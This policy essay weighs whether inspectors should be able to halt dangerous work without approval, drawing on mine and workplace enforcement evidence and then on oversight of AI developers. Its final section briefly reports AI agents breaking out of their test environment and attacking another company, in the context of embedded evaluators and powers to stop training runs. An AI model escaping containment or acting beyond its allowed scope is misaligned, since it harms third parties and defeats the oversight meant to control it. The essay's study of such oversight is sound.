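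MSHA issued 369 citations and orders to Massey and its subsidiary over the conditions it found after the explosion. *MSHA points to 'corporate culture' as UBB blast cause* (Schmidt, 2011) reports that the company faced $10.8 million in civil penalties. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, settled with federal prosecutors for $209 million in December 2011. It agreed to improve safety and to drop its challenges to about 6,500 violations, almost a tenth of the national backlog.

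Prosecutors also charged individuals. Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiring to obstruct MSHA. In 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of more serious charges. A judge sentenced him to a year in prison.

### Why the closures were not enough

Inspectors already had the legal power to close the areas where the explosion began and spread. The Freeman case had shown that coal dust could justify an imminent-danger order. Yet inspectors issued only one imminent-danger order at Upper Big Branch in 2009 and none in 2010. Their other closure orders required a violation, and the mine had many violations.

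The March closure is the clearest example. MSHA staff were at the tailgate on March 9, 10 and 11, while the longwall was idle. They made the company correct the airflow but did not cite the missing second row of supports. An inspector who noticed the gap could have kept the tailgate closed until the company installed them. More power to close the mine would not have helped, because the inspectors did not recognize the problem.

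More power might have helped inspectors deal with the mine's overall record. The company could reopen an area as soon as it fixed the violation that had closed it, however many times it had broken the same rule. MSHA could have used a pattern notice to make the consequences of each new serious violation more severe, or asked a court to impose conditions on the whole mine. Senior officials, lawyers and judges control those remedies, so even an inspector who had recognized every hazard at Upper Big Branch could not have used them alone.

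This does not show that the closures of 2009 and 2010 were useless. They may have prevented a roof fall or an earlier explosion, but there would be no inquiry into a disaster that didn't happen. One mine with dishonest managers also can't show how the power works at mines where managers cooperate. National death counts are of little use in assessing the risk of rare disasters. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mining deaths rise in 2010* (2011) reports 34 mining deaths in 2009, the fewest on record up to then. The next year 71 miners died, 29 of them at Upper Big Branch.

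## Whether enforcement reduces injuries in mines and other workplaces

Safety inspections seem to reduce injuries at the workplaces inspectors visit, by 3% to 10% in most of the better estimates. These estimates come mainly from factories, warehouses and nursing homes, where federal inspectors can't stop work. Studies of mines are fewer and harder to interpret, and none compares inspectors who can close a workplace with inspectors who have to ask a judge to do it.

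### Why raw comparisons mislead

Inspectors tend to visit more dangerous workplaces. About 41% of federal OSHA's inspections in fiscal 2015 followed a serious accident, a complaint or a referral, according to figures in Li and Singleton (2017), *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. OSHA aimed many of the others at workplaces with high injury rates. A simple comparison would therefore find more injuries at inspected workplaces than at the rest, and could wrongly suggest that inspections cause injuries.

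Comparing a workplace before and after an inspection can lead to the opposite mistake. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year even without an inspection. If OSHA picks factories because of their bad years, inspections will appear to cause improvements that would have happened anyway.

Researchers therefore look for cases in which something other than danger determined which workplaces inspectors visited. Lotteries are best, but researchers also use new laws, disasters at other mines, and cutoffs that separate nearly identical workplaces.

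### What death rates can't show

By 2013 the death rate among American coal miners was about 4% of its 1900 level, according to *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015). Mining itself changed too much over that time for the decline to be credited to inspectors.

In the early 1900s a miner usually worked alone in a "room", digging out coal that helped hold up the roof. Companies paid miners by the amount of coal they dug, and the last of it was the easiest to dig because the weight of the roof had loosened it. Miners therefore had a reason to stay until just before the roof fell, and some stayed too long. Mines no longer work this way. Companies have also moved much of their coal production to the surface, where an explosion or collapse that kills a whole crew is extremely unlikely. That shift would have lowered the industry's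 average death rate even if no individual mine had become safer.

The fall in the number of mining deaths since 1978 is an even worse guide, because far fewer people now mine coal.

Deaths also fell steeply in other jobs. By Representative Daniels's figures, 55 Americans a day died from their work around 1970. About 14 a day die now, in a workforce roughly twice as large. Even if Daniels's figure was a third too high, the death rate per worker has fallen by about four-fifths, although federal OSHA inspectors never got closure power. Part of this fall came from a shift to office work rather than from safety rules.

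Gowrisankaran and colleagues give death rates for several jobs in 2012, per 100,000 full-time workers:

| Job | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Logging | 127.8 |
| Fishing | 117.0 |
| Roofing | 40.5 |
| Coal mining | 18.0 |
| Cement and concrete manufacturing | 16.0 |

In 2012, coal miners were less than half as likely as roofers to die at work. But no mine disaster happened that year, and coal mining differs from roofing in many ways besides the powers of its inspectors.

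Short-run trends are just as hard to interpret. American employers reported 2.5 million nonfatal injuries and illnesses in 2024, the fewest since 2003. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026) attributed this partly to OSHA's focus on dangerous industries and partly to a decline in Covid-19.

The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources* claims that no reliable evidence shows the 1977 Mine Act made mines any safer. That is fair as a comment on the death counts, but the counts don't show that the Act failed either, because the trend in deaths has so many causes.

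### The coal laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969

To improve on the raw trend, Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, examined whether it changed direction when each federal coal law took effect. They concluded that the laws of 1941 and 1969 significantly reduced the death rate, but they did not credit the 1952 law with doing so.

The 1941 law only let federal inspectors visit mines and publish what they found. The 1952 law was the first to let them close one. On this evidence, inspection and publicity saved lives, and the first closure power made no visible difference.

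The 1952 power was largely limited to disasters, however, so a weak result is little evidence about the much broader power that mine inspectors have had since 1969. The 1969 law changed the standards, the fines and the number of inspections along with the closure power, so a change in the trend can't show which of them caused it.

Another weakness, according to Kniesner and Leeth (2003) in *Data Mining Mining Data*, is that such studies do not directly measure what inspectors did. If a new machine, for example, made deaths fall faster after a law passed, researchers would credit the law.

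### Fines and closure orders in coal mines

Kniesner and Leeth used the inspectors' records instead. They seem to be the only researchers who have estimated the effect of withdrawal orders separately from that of fines. Their quarterly data cover American underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997 and include injuries that made a miner miss at least a day of work.

They reported that no regression of a mine's injuries on its own fines and orders showed a benefit, and they attributed this to the targeting problem, in which injuries bring more inspections. That overstates the point a little, because their appendix shows some small negative effects on injuries, including one for a mine's own withdrawal orders. They then looked instead at fines and orders at the other mines in the same MSHA district, since strict inspectors nearby may make a manager more careful before anyone visits.

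They then tried more than 200 versions of the analysis and deliberately kept the one most favorable to MSHA. In that version, a 10% increase in inspections that led to fines was associated with 2.5% fewer injuries, and a 10% increase in inspections that led to withdrawal orders was associated with 1.6% fewer. Because orders were much rarer than fines, each inspection that led to an order appeared to prevent about eight times as many injuries as one that led to a fine.

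That result is not reliable evidence for closure orders, because only one version in more than 200 met Kniesner and Leeth's conditions, and chance alone could easily produce one. They offered it as an upper limit, not as their best guess. Even with that estimate, they calculated that MSHA would need about 3,600 extra inspections to prevent one injury, at a cost of at least $464,000 in inspectors' pay, while they valued the injury at about $219,000.

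They also suggested moving a quarter of MSHA's coal enforcement budget to heart screening and defibrillators, which they thought would add almost 700,000 years of life. Only about 71,000 people worked in coal mining in 2000, so one year's spending would have to add nearly ten years of life per worker. They wrongly assumed that every dollar would buy as much health as the first.

There are better reasons to doubt that their study measures the value of closure power. They looked at orders in the rest of the district, which tests whether closures make other managers careful but not whether an order protects the miners it sends out of a tunnel. They also excluded ventilation and dust inspections because they classed these as health inspections, although bad air and coal dust cause explosions. Fewer than one in 200 of the injuries they counted was fatal, so an enforcement policy that prevented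 disasters but not sprained backs would have looked nearly useless.

Their records give a much fuller picture of closures than the court cases can. In these mines, inspectors issued 6,086 imminent-danger orders with a known end date, or roughly one per mine every three years. The average metal or nonmetal mine today would receive one about every 45 years. Half of all withdrawal orders ended within a day, but a few lasted for years.

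| Order, underground coal mines, 1983–1997 | Number | Median length | A quarter lasted at least | One in 20 lasted at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | 6,086 | 1 day | 8 days | 178 days |
| Failure to abate | 8,651 | 3 days | 25 days | 282 days |
| Unwarrantable failure, first order | 8,186 | 1 day | 5 days | 52 days |
| Unwarrantable failure, later orders | 13,781 | Same day | 2 days | 26 days |

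Some of the very long closures probably involved tunnels or machines that the operator didn't need back. Only about one order in six was for imminent danger, and Kniesner and Leeth combined all kinds of orders when estimating the effect on injuries. They also counted only inspections that found a serious violation, so they would have excluded an imminent-danger order for a natural hazard.

### How mines react to a disaster nearby

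A disaster at one mine makes managers at others nervous, whether or not their own mines have become more dangerous. Gowrisankaran and colleagues used this to study what mines do when accidents suddenly seem more costly. They followed underground coal mines from 2000 to see what happened after five disasters that each killed at least five people, leaving out the mines where the disasters occurred.

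In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state had 18% fewer of the less severe accidents. Deaths per hour worked were 80% lower, but that figure is unreliable because deaths had already been unusually low in some quarters before the disasters. The mines also produced 11% less coal per hour of work. Census data suggest that coal companies in those states employed over 40% more managers and supervisors, so they may have been paying people to watch for hazards.

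MSHA did not inspect these mines more often or fine them more. Managers apparently became more careful on their own, perhaps because they feared public anger, lawsuits or prosecution. The safety improvement lasted no longer than the first few years.

The researchers also looked at mines where a single miner had died. Inspections at these mines did increase, by 31% in the following year. Less severe accidents fell by 14% in the second year, but severe accidents didn't change measurably. This result is disappointing for inspectors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inspections, since a death at a mine would frighten its managers even if MSHA did nothing. Severe accidents are also so rare at any one mine that a real improvement would be hard to detect.

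Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated that the coal lost after a disaster was worth about 2.5 times as much as the injuries and deaths avoided. The estimate depends on valuing a life at $6.5 million, on an uncertain figure for deaths avoided, and on data from only five disasters. Still, it suggests that extra safety in mines can be expensive, so it matters whether inspectors close the right places.

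### What happened when mine owners had to tell investors

Since 2010, federal law has required publicly traded mine owners to report their safety records, including imminent-danger orders, to investors. The law brought more publicity to records that were already on MSHA's website, but it gave inspectors no new power.

Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared mines whose owners had to make these reports with mines whose owners did not. Injuries fell by 13% at the mines with reporting owners relative to the others, and labor productivity fell by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 owners that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and citations per inspection hour fell by about 11%.

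Investors evidently noticed when companies disclosed imminent-danger orders. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, estimated that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value after disclosing one. For a company worth $1 billion, that is about $4 million, far more than the fine for a typical violation. Mutual funds also sold more of their shares when a company reported an order to investors than when the order appeared only on MSHA's website.

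The timing weakens the comparison, because Congress passed the disclosure law three months after the Upper Big Branch explosion, and large public companies may have reacted more strongly to the explosion than private quarry owners did. Mine operators also report their own injury counts, and a company that has to show its safety record to shareholders has a new reason to leave some injuries out. The fall in citations is less likely to reflect underreporting, because inspectors write the citations.

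If the result is right, a closure order works partly because other people learn about it. A judge's order would presumably have worried investors at least as much as an inspector's.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

The evidence on ordinary workplaces is much better, because safety agencies have chosen some of them at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched each of 409 California firms in high-injury industries, randomly picked for inspection between 1996 and 2006, with a similar firm that had not been inspected. After an inspection, injury claims fell by about 9% and the cost of those claims fell by 26%. There was no detectable change in sales, employment or firm survival.

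The US Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title, rates its evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which California drew the names, so they chose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited. Still, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

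The same three researchers later studied a federal OSHA program that used a lottery to choose which dangerous workplaces to inspect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of 9%.

Their first analysis of the lottery, using the method they had committed to in advance, gave a smaller estimate. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that across 13,251 workplaces, those selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not selected. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

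About a fifth of the workplaces selected by the lottery never got their inspection, and about a quarter of the others got one anyway, so the two groups differed less than planned. The 9% estimate probably allows for this and also covers a longer period, which would help explain why it is larger than the 3% estimate. The 3% estimate is safer to quote because nobody could have chosen the method after seeing the result.

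Li and Singleton found a much larger effect with a different method. OSHA's priority list included only workplaces above a certain injury rate, so they compared workplaces just above that cutoff with those just below it, since the two groups should have been about equally dangerous. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by about 23 percentage points. They calculated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers, a reduction of about 20%. But this estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and it may depend on the years they chose. When they used only the data collected in 2007, the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

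OSHA spent about $3,400 on each inspection in its lottery program. By either estimate from the lottery, preventing a serious injury cost the agency a few thousand dollars at most, while Kniesner and Leeth put the cost in coal mines at $464,000 or more. Some of this gap may be error. The most likely explanation for the rest is that a first visit in years prevents more injuries than a fifth visit in three months. By Kniesner and Leeth's figures, MSHA spent over 150 times as much on enforcement per coal worker as OSHA and the states spent per worker in manufacturing and construction.

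If that is right, the mining results suggest at most that MSHA had already prevented most of the injuries that an extra visit could prevent. They can't show whether mine inspectors are worth having.

Choosing better where to send inspectors might prevent more injuries than sending them more often. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to find the workplaces where a visit would help most. That would have spared up to 16,000 workers over the decade they studied, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Inspecting the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many, and an agency could explain that choice to employers more easily.

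### Publicity and penalties

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when it proposed a fine of $40,000 or more. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared employers near workplaces whose fines fell just above that amount with employers near workplaces whose fines fell just below it. After a press release, nearby employers in the same industry improved their compliance, and their workers had fewer injuries. He calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

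After OSHA issued a press release about violations at a workplace, violations fell by 73% at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, and the effect was still visible 31 miles away. A former head of OSHA said companies' lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine. In *Regulation by Shaming*, a set of slides on the same research, Johnson (2022) adds that the effect was much larger where unions were strong, which fits his explanation that employers were trying to avoid trouble with their own workers.

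The main weakness is that OSHA finds violations through inspections, and it inspects only some of the neighbors. The figure of 210 inspections also measures compliance rather than safety, and the two can differ widely. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (2026), a survey of earlier reviews, cites an analysis of many studies in which inspections cut the odds of breaking safety rules by 35% but the odds of a compensation claim by only 4%.

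Penalties also seem to matter. In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) reviewed enforcement studies from several decades and found that inspections reduced injuries when they led to penalties. They also found some evidence that inspections without penalties had no effect. Cam Mustard, who headed the institute that carried out the review, said that an actual penalty was much more effective than the possibility of an inspection, according to EHS Today.

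According to OHS Canada, the review treated an order to an employer as a kind of penalty and found that orders worked even without a fine. This finding may not apply to closure orders, because most of the orders were presumably instructions to fix something while work continued. Mustard described some of them as relatively easy to deal with.

Selection may also explain part of the difference between visits with and without penalties, because inspectors penalize workplaces where they find something wrong, and those workplaces have more room to improve. An inspector who finds a safe factory will issue no penalty and prevent no injuries, but that doesn't mean the inspection failed. An earlier review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, was more cautious. It concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the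 short term, that the effect of fines is uncertain, and that the evidence was of low or very low quality.

Heavy penalties can also reduce employment. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Employment grew by about 5% at plants with fines below $100 per worker. At plants with higher fines, employment fell by about 1% and the chance of closing permanently rose by about 70%. Watson suggests that small fines often prompt managers to fix problems that were worth fixing anyway, while large fines accompany hazards that are expensive to remove.

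### Whether it matters who can stop work

These studies show, with qualifications, that enforcement reduces injuries, but they provide little evidence about who should be able to stop work. An ideal test would randomly give some inspectors the power to order closures and require others to go to court. Nobody has run such a test, and the nearest substitutes are poor.

The best comparison is between the two lottery studies. Injuries fell by about 9% in both, although California's inspectors can put a red tag on a dangerous machine or work area and the federal inspectors in the OSHA program could not. Closure power therefore doesn't seem necessary for an inspection to have its usual effect.

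But this comparison uses two numbers from different industries and years, and one of them might really be 3%. Red tags are also rare. At the rate California's labor task force later issued them, 409 inspections would have produced about ten. Even if each had prevented an accident, the average would hardly have changed. Inspectors might also get quick repairs by mentioning a red tag without issuing one, which would leave no record.

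Closure power is for the rare case in which somebody may die within hours, so injury counts are the wrong way to judge it. Most of the injuries in these studies are cuts, strains and falls that nobody would go to court over. GAO estimated that OSHA inspectors found about 2,130 cases of imminent danger in fiscal 1988. If delay in getting workers out caused one death in every hundred of those cases, about 21 people would die each year. That is too few to stand out among the roughly 5,000 Americans who now die at work annually, but enough to justify changing the law.

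A regulator of AI developers would face a worse version of the same difficulty because it would be trying to prevent events that may never have happened before. It could not wait for a change in the accident rate to learn whether its inspectors had the right powers.

For ordinary workplaces, researchers could learn more from how quickly employers respond to an inspector's warning than from injury counts, if OSHA and the states recorded response times. They could then compare states with and without red tags. An inspector's power to order workers out of a dangerous trench adds a great deal if employers often keep digging in Texas but not in California, and little if employers everywhere clear the trench within minutes.

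## Weighing delay against mistaken closures

Injury statistics can't show who should be able to stop work, so the choice depends on how the mistakes under each arrangement compare. If an inspector has to wait for approval, a real danger may kill someone in the meantime, but an inspector who can act alone may close a safe workplace that a senior official would have left open. Simple arithmetic can show which mistake is likely to do more harm.

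### A model of the two mistakes

Suppose an inspector believes there is an imminent danger. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the inspector is right.
- *L* is the loss if an accident happens.
- *a* is the chance that a real danger strikes while the inspector waits for approval.
- *q* is the share of wrong findings that senior review would catch.
- *K* is the cost of one wrongful closure.

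Waiting costs *p* × *a* × *L* on average, because it does harm only if the inspector is right and the accident happens during the wait. Acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × *q* × *K*. Only the mistakes that a reviewer would have caught count here, since the rest would lead to a closure either way. Leaving out smaller terms, such as the reviewers' time, immediate power is better when:

*p* × *a* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *K*

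In an invented example, half of an inspector's findings are right, review would catch half of the wrong ones, a wrongful closure costs $500,000, and an accident costs $130 million. The accident figure is 20 deaths at $6.5 million each, the value of a life that Gowrisankaran and colleagues used for coal mines. If a real danger has a 1% chance of causing an accident during the wait for approval, waiting costs an average of $650,000 per finding and letting the inspector act alone costs $125,000, so the inspector should have immediate power. If the chance is 0.1%, waiting costs $65,000, so approval should come first. The two costs are equal when this chance, *a*, is about 0.19%, or one in 520.

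Judges weigh injunctions in much the same way. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) gave a formula for the decision. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction only if the harm from wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the chance that refusing is wrong, exceeds the harm from wrongly granting it, multiplied by the chance that granting is wrong. This is the inequality above with *a* and *q* both equal to 1. Those two terms matter here because the question is whether to wait for a second opinion, not just whether to stop. Posner offered his formula as an aid to thinking and admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on its terms, and nobody can do so reliably for mine closures either.

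### What changes the answer

Each row of this table changes one number in the example.

| Change | Break-even value of *a* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19% |
| The inspector is right nine times in ten | 0.02% |
| The inspector is right one time in ten | 1.7% |
| Review catches every wrong finding | 0.38% |
| A wrongful closure costs $5 million | 1.9% |
| The accident would kill one person (*L* = $6.5 million) | 3.8% |

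Dangers that threaten only one person are often cheap to remove, which weakens the case for approval that the last row seems to support. If an inspector tells a driver to climb down from a truck and put on a harness, a mistaken order might cost $500. The break-even chance is then about one in 26,000, and it would be silly to wait for a supervisor. Halting an AI training run could cost far more than closing part of a mine, but the accident it prevented could also be far worse.

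*a* depends heavily on how long approval takes. If a danger causes an accident about once a month on average, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, the chance of an accident reaches break-even after about 83 minutes, with the other numbers unchanged. Waiting overnight for a judge would therefore be a mistake, but a ten-minute phone call to a supervisor would be worthwhile if it caught just 6% of wrong findings. It would be better still to get people out first and call afterward, since a ten-minute closure does little harm.

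The model leaves out the cost of senior officials rejecting correct findings, which may not be small because the danger then continues long after the wait for approval is over. If they reject one correct finding in 100, and each rejected danger has a 20% chance of causing the accident, the average cost of requiring approval in the example rises by $130,000. That is enough to justify immediate power even if approval takes no time.

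### Inspectors who see different things

The model uses a single value for *p*, but inspectors differ a good deal. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in Seattle and the surrounding county, described in *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017). The health department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to visit restaurants in pairs for over four months. The two inspectors scored each restaurant separately, then compared notes, and they disagreed 60% of the time. In more than 28,000 inspections that staff did alone, those in the program found 17% to 19% more violations than the others, and their results seemed to vary less from one inspector to another.

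Inspectors may disagree less often about closing a restaurant than about which violations to cite. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, report that paired inspectors often cited different violations even when they agreed about the risks, and that they were more consistent about the violations most directly linked to illness.

Chicago's records show similar differences without an experiment. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) compares visits to the same restaurants by different groups of inspectors. One group often found violations where another group had found none on the previous visit, and the reverse was much less common. Changes in the restaurants between visits wouldn't consistently make one group look stricter. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) cites an older study in which results varied widely among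 190 Tennessee inspectors, each with at least 100 inspections.

Mine operators have the same complaint. ICF Consulting's *Mine Inspection Program Evaluation* (2003), which MSHA commissioned, drew on interviews with about 100 people at the agency and in the industry. Mine staff said different inspectors and district offices "make their own rules". The staff have an obvious interest in saying so, but the consultants also concluded that MSHA needed to look harder at whether its inspectors were consistent.

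The stakes in bank supervision are closer to those of a closure. US examiners visit banks, study their loans, meet their managers and rate their soundness from 1 (best) to 5. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) used the rotation of examiners among banks to separate the examiner's influence from the bank's condition. It estimated that a healthy bank that deserved a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting an unsatisfactory rating because of who examined it. The bank also had a 5% chance of getting a 1, which would bring too little scrutiny.

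Agarwal and colleagues found that the examiners predicted trouble better than a simple formula based on the banks' figures, which is a reason to keep some role for judgment. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, for example, examiners rated it 3 overall because of worries about its management, although they rated everything else 2. *Weighted Noise* (2024), a later version of the paper, concludes that moderate limits on how examiners weigh subjective issues would make the ratings more accurate. A short list of conditions that justify a mine closure, with some room for judgment, might work in the same way.

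Some of this judgment depends on knowledge of the place that a superior may lack. In February 2012, inspectors who didn't know the Voyager No. 7 mine cited it for cracks in the side walls of a tunnel. MSHA argued that managers had left an obvious hazard alone for at least a month. But the agency's regular inspector had seen the same areas in that period, and his opinion didn't support the citations, according to a 2014 decision by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. But familiarity can also make an inspector too comfortable with a hazard, which is one reason to rotate inspectors. MSHA staff told ICF Consulting that rotation brought a fresh view of each mine.

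### What a senior reviewer adds

*q* is large only if senior officials notice mistakes that inspectors miss. There is little direct evidence on how often they do. MSHA supervisors must review every inspector's work each year, on paper and in the field, and inspectors and supervisors told ICF Consulting that these reviews exposed inconsistencies. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2012) found that problems with inspections, citations and supervisory reviews kept recurring after MSHA's own audits had identified them. For 10% of the corrections that auditors checked, MSHA could not show that it had made them. The supervisors' reviews take place after an inspection, so they are only a rough guide to how well a supervisor would judge a dangerous roof over the phone.

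A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence about the value of discretion within an agency. The state's pollution board can order a factory to close or have its water and electricity cut off. Starting in August 2009, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the inspection rate at 480 randomly chosen plants, and compared them with 480 others (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The board had to assign the extra visits at random and could not choose where to send inspectors. According to preliminary results from 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs, recently retired board staff made the extra visits, raising the average from about two visits a year to four. The plants with extra visits received more citations and more threats of closure, but their compliance improved only slightly.

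Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random visits had gone to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The researchers used the experiment to model how the board and the plants behaved. In their simulations, inspections that the board chose led to three times as much pollution control as the same number of random ones, even though the board had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

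This result supports letting an agency use its knowledge to decide where to look. It doesn't test whether an inspector should be able to close a plant, because other officials at the board made that decision after reading the inspector's report. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) describes a case in which this process took more than four months. An inspector visited a plant on September 5, 2008, and the board ordered it to close on January 12. The plant installed pollution controls within 16 days of the order.

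By the supplement's estimates, even when a plant's last reading was more than five times the legal limit, the board took no further action within 60 days about 70% of the time. This suggests that senior officials can fail to act on sound reports far more often than the one time in 100 assumed earlier, although the board may have had good reason to give some of those plants more time, and pollution rarely requires a decision within the hour.

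### Capture, pressure and blame

The model starts when an inspector reports a danger, so it leaves out inspectors who see one and keep quiet. The strongest evidence of this problem in Gujarat is about private auditors, not government inspectors. The state required some plants to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were typically higher. At some of the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives by assigning them at random, paying them from a central fund and having others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

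Government inspectors should be harder to capture because the companies they inspect don't pay them. An embedded evaluator contracted by the AI developer would be in much the same position as the original auditors. Independent repeat checks can help against this kind of capture, but senior approval doesn't, because a captured inspector sends nothing up for approval.

Pressure can also reach an inspector through superiors, as the state inspector at Centralia feared before the 1947 explosion. In New York, bar owners and food writers protested after a health inspector objected to raw egg in cocktails, and the health department overruled the inspector, according to Stanford RegLab's *Could Peer Review for Public Servants Make the Law More Consistent?*. The inspector may well have been too strict, but public protest is a poor way to find out. When a superior gives in to a company's complaints,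 the reversal looks like a corrected mistake whether or not the inspector was wrong.

Inspectors may also hold back when their findings have larger consequences. Seattle's county later made restaurants display a safety rating based on their inspections. Inspectors then cited fewer of the most serious violations, although a separate team of contractors saw no appreciable improvement in how restaurants handled food. Ho and Elias concluded that the ratings had made inspectors more reluctant to cite violations. Elias had managed the county's food program, so she had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

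A mine inspector who can close a tunnel without approval may feel the same reluctance, especially if the operator is likely to complain. But an inspector who leaves the tunnel open may have to explain a death. Nobody seems to have measured which fear is stronger among mine inspectors. Requiring approval could also make inspectors less careful, since someone else will check their work. So *p* may depend on who has the power to stop work, and a rate measured under one arrangement might not hold under the other.

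### How unused power changes bargaining

An inspector with the power to close a mine can influence its managers without using it. In another invented example, a repair costs $5,000 and closing the section costs $40,000 a shift. A foreman who knows the inspector can close the section on the spot will probably make the repair, and no order will be recorded. If the inspector can only recommend a lawsuit, and the foreman thinks there is a one-in-100 chance of losing a shift as a result, his expected loss is only $400, far less than the cost of the repair. He may still make the repair out of concern for his crew, but the inspector has much less influence over him.

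The best evidence from mines is indirect. Inspectors sometimes ask for changes that no rule requires, which mine staff call "punch list items". Mine staff told ICF Consulting that they had to take these requests as seriously as citations to avoid an adversarial relationship with the inspector. Some also doubted that the fines did much to improve safety, so managers may have been worried about something other than the fines. They may have feared closure, but they may also have feared more citations from an inspector who would be back within months.

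Banks also adjust before examiners rate them. Agarwal and colleagues found that in states where examiners' ratings were harder to predict, banks held more capital and lent less than similar banks elsewhere. This may make the banks safer, but businesses and households get fewer loans. Mine managers might likewise agree to unnecessary work because they fear a closure. The comparison should include these harms, which would not appear in a count of wrongful closures.

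The results in Gujarat suggest that a threat of closure must be believable to work. The extra inspections led to more threats but little more compliance, and plants had good reason to expect that the board would do nothing further. If OSHA almost never goes to court, a contractor who knows this may also do little in response to an inspector's warning.

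## Who could order an AI developer to stop under current law and proposals

No federal law gives anyone a power designed to halt a training run, so an evaluator at an AI developer can't threaten a closure. The federal government has forced a developer to take models offline once, in June 2026, using export controls. The other arrangements for stopping AI work are companies' promises, bills Congress has not passed, and industry proposals.

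| Who decides | What they could stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing; they inspect, report and publish | Working under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| The Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to a model | Used on June 12, lifted on June 30 |
| The Department of Homeland Security | A model, in certain emergencies | House bill, not law |
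| The government, with a court challenge afterward | The release of a model | Senate draft, not law |
| A court, at the government's request | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft bill by Anthropic, which promised to revise part of it |
| The government | Risky training | Outline by Anthropic's chief executive |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive cited the attack when he promised to bring in embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that these evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. He did not include stopping work among their tasks, and he added that pacing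 AI development did not mean halting training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. On September 29 both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

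Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

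In November, METR published its first assessment under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the October terms. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's reasoning. If an evaluator could halt a training run, whoever reviewed the decision would need access to the same non-public information.

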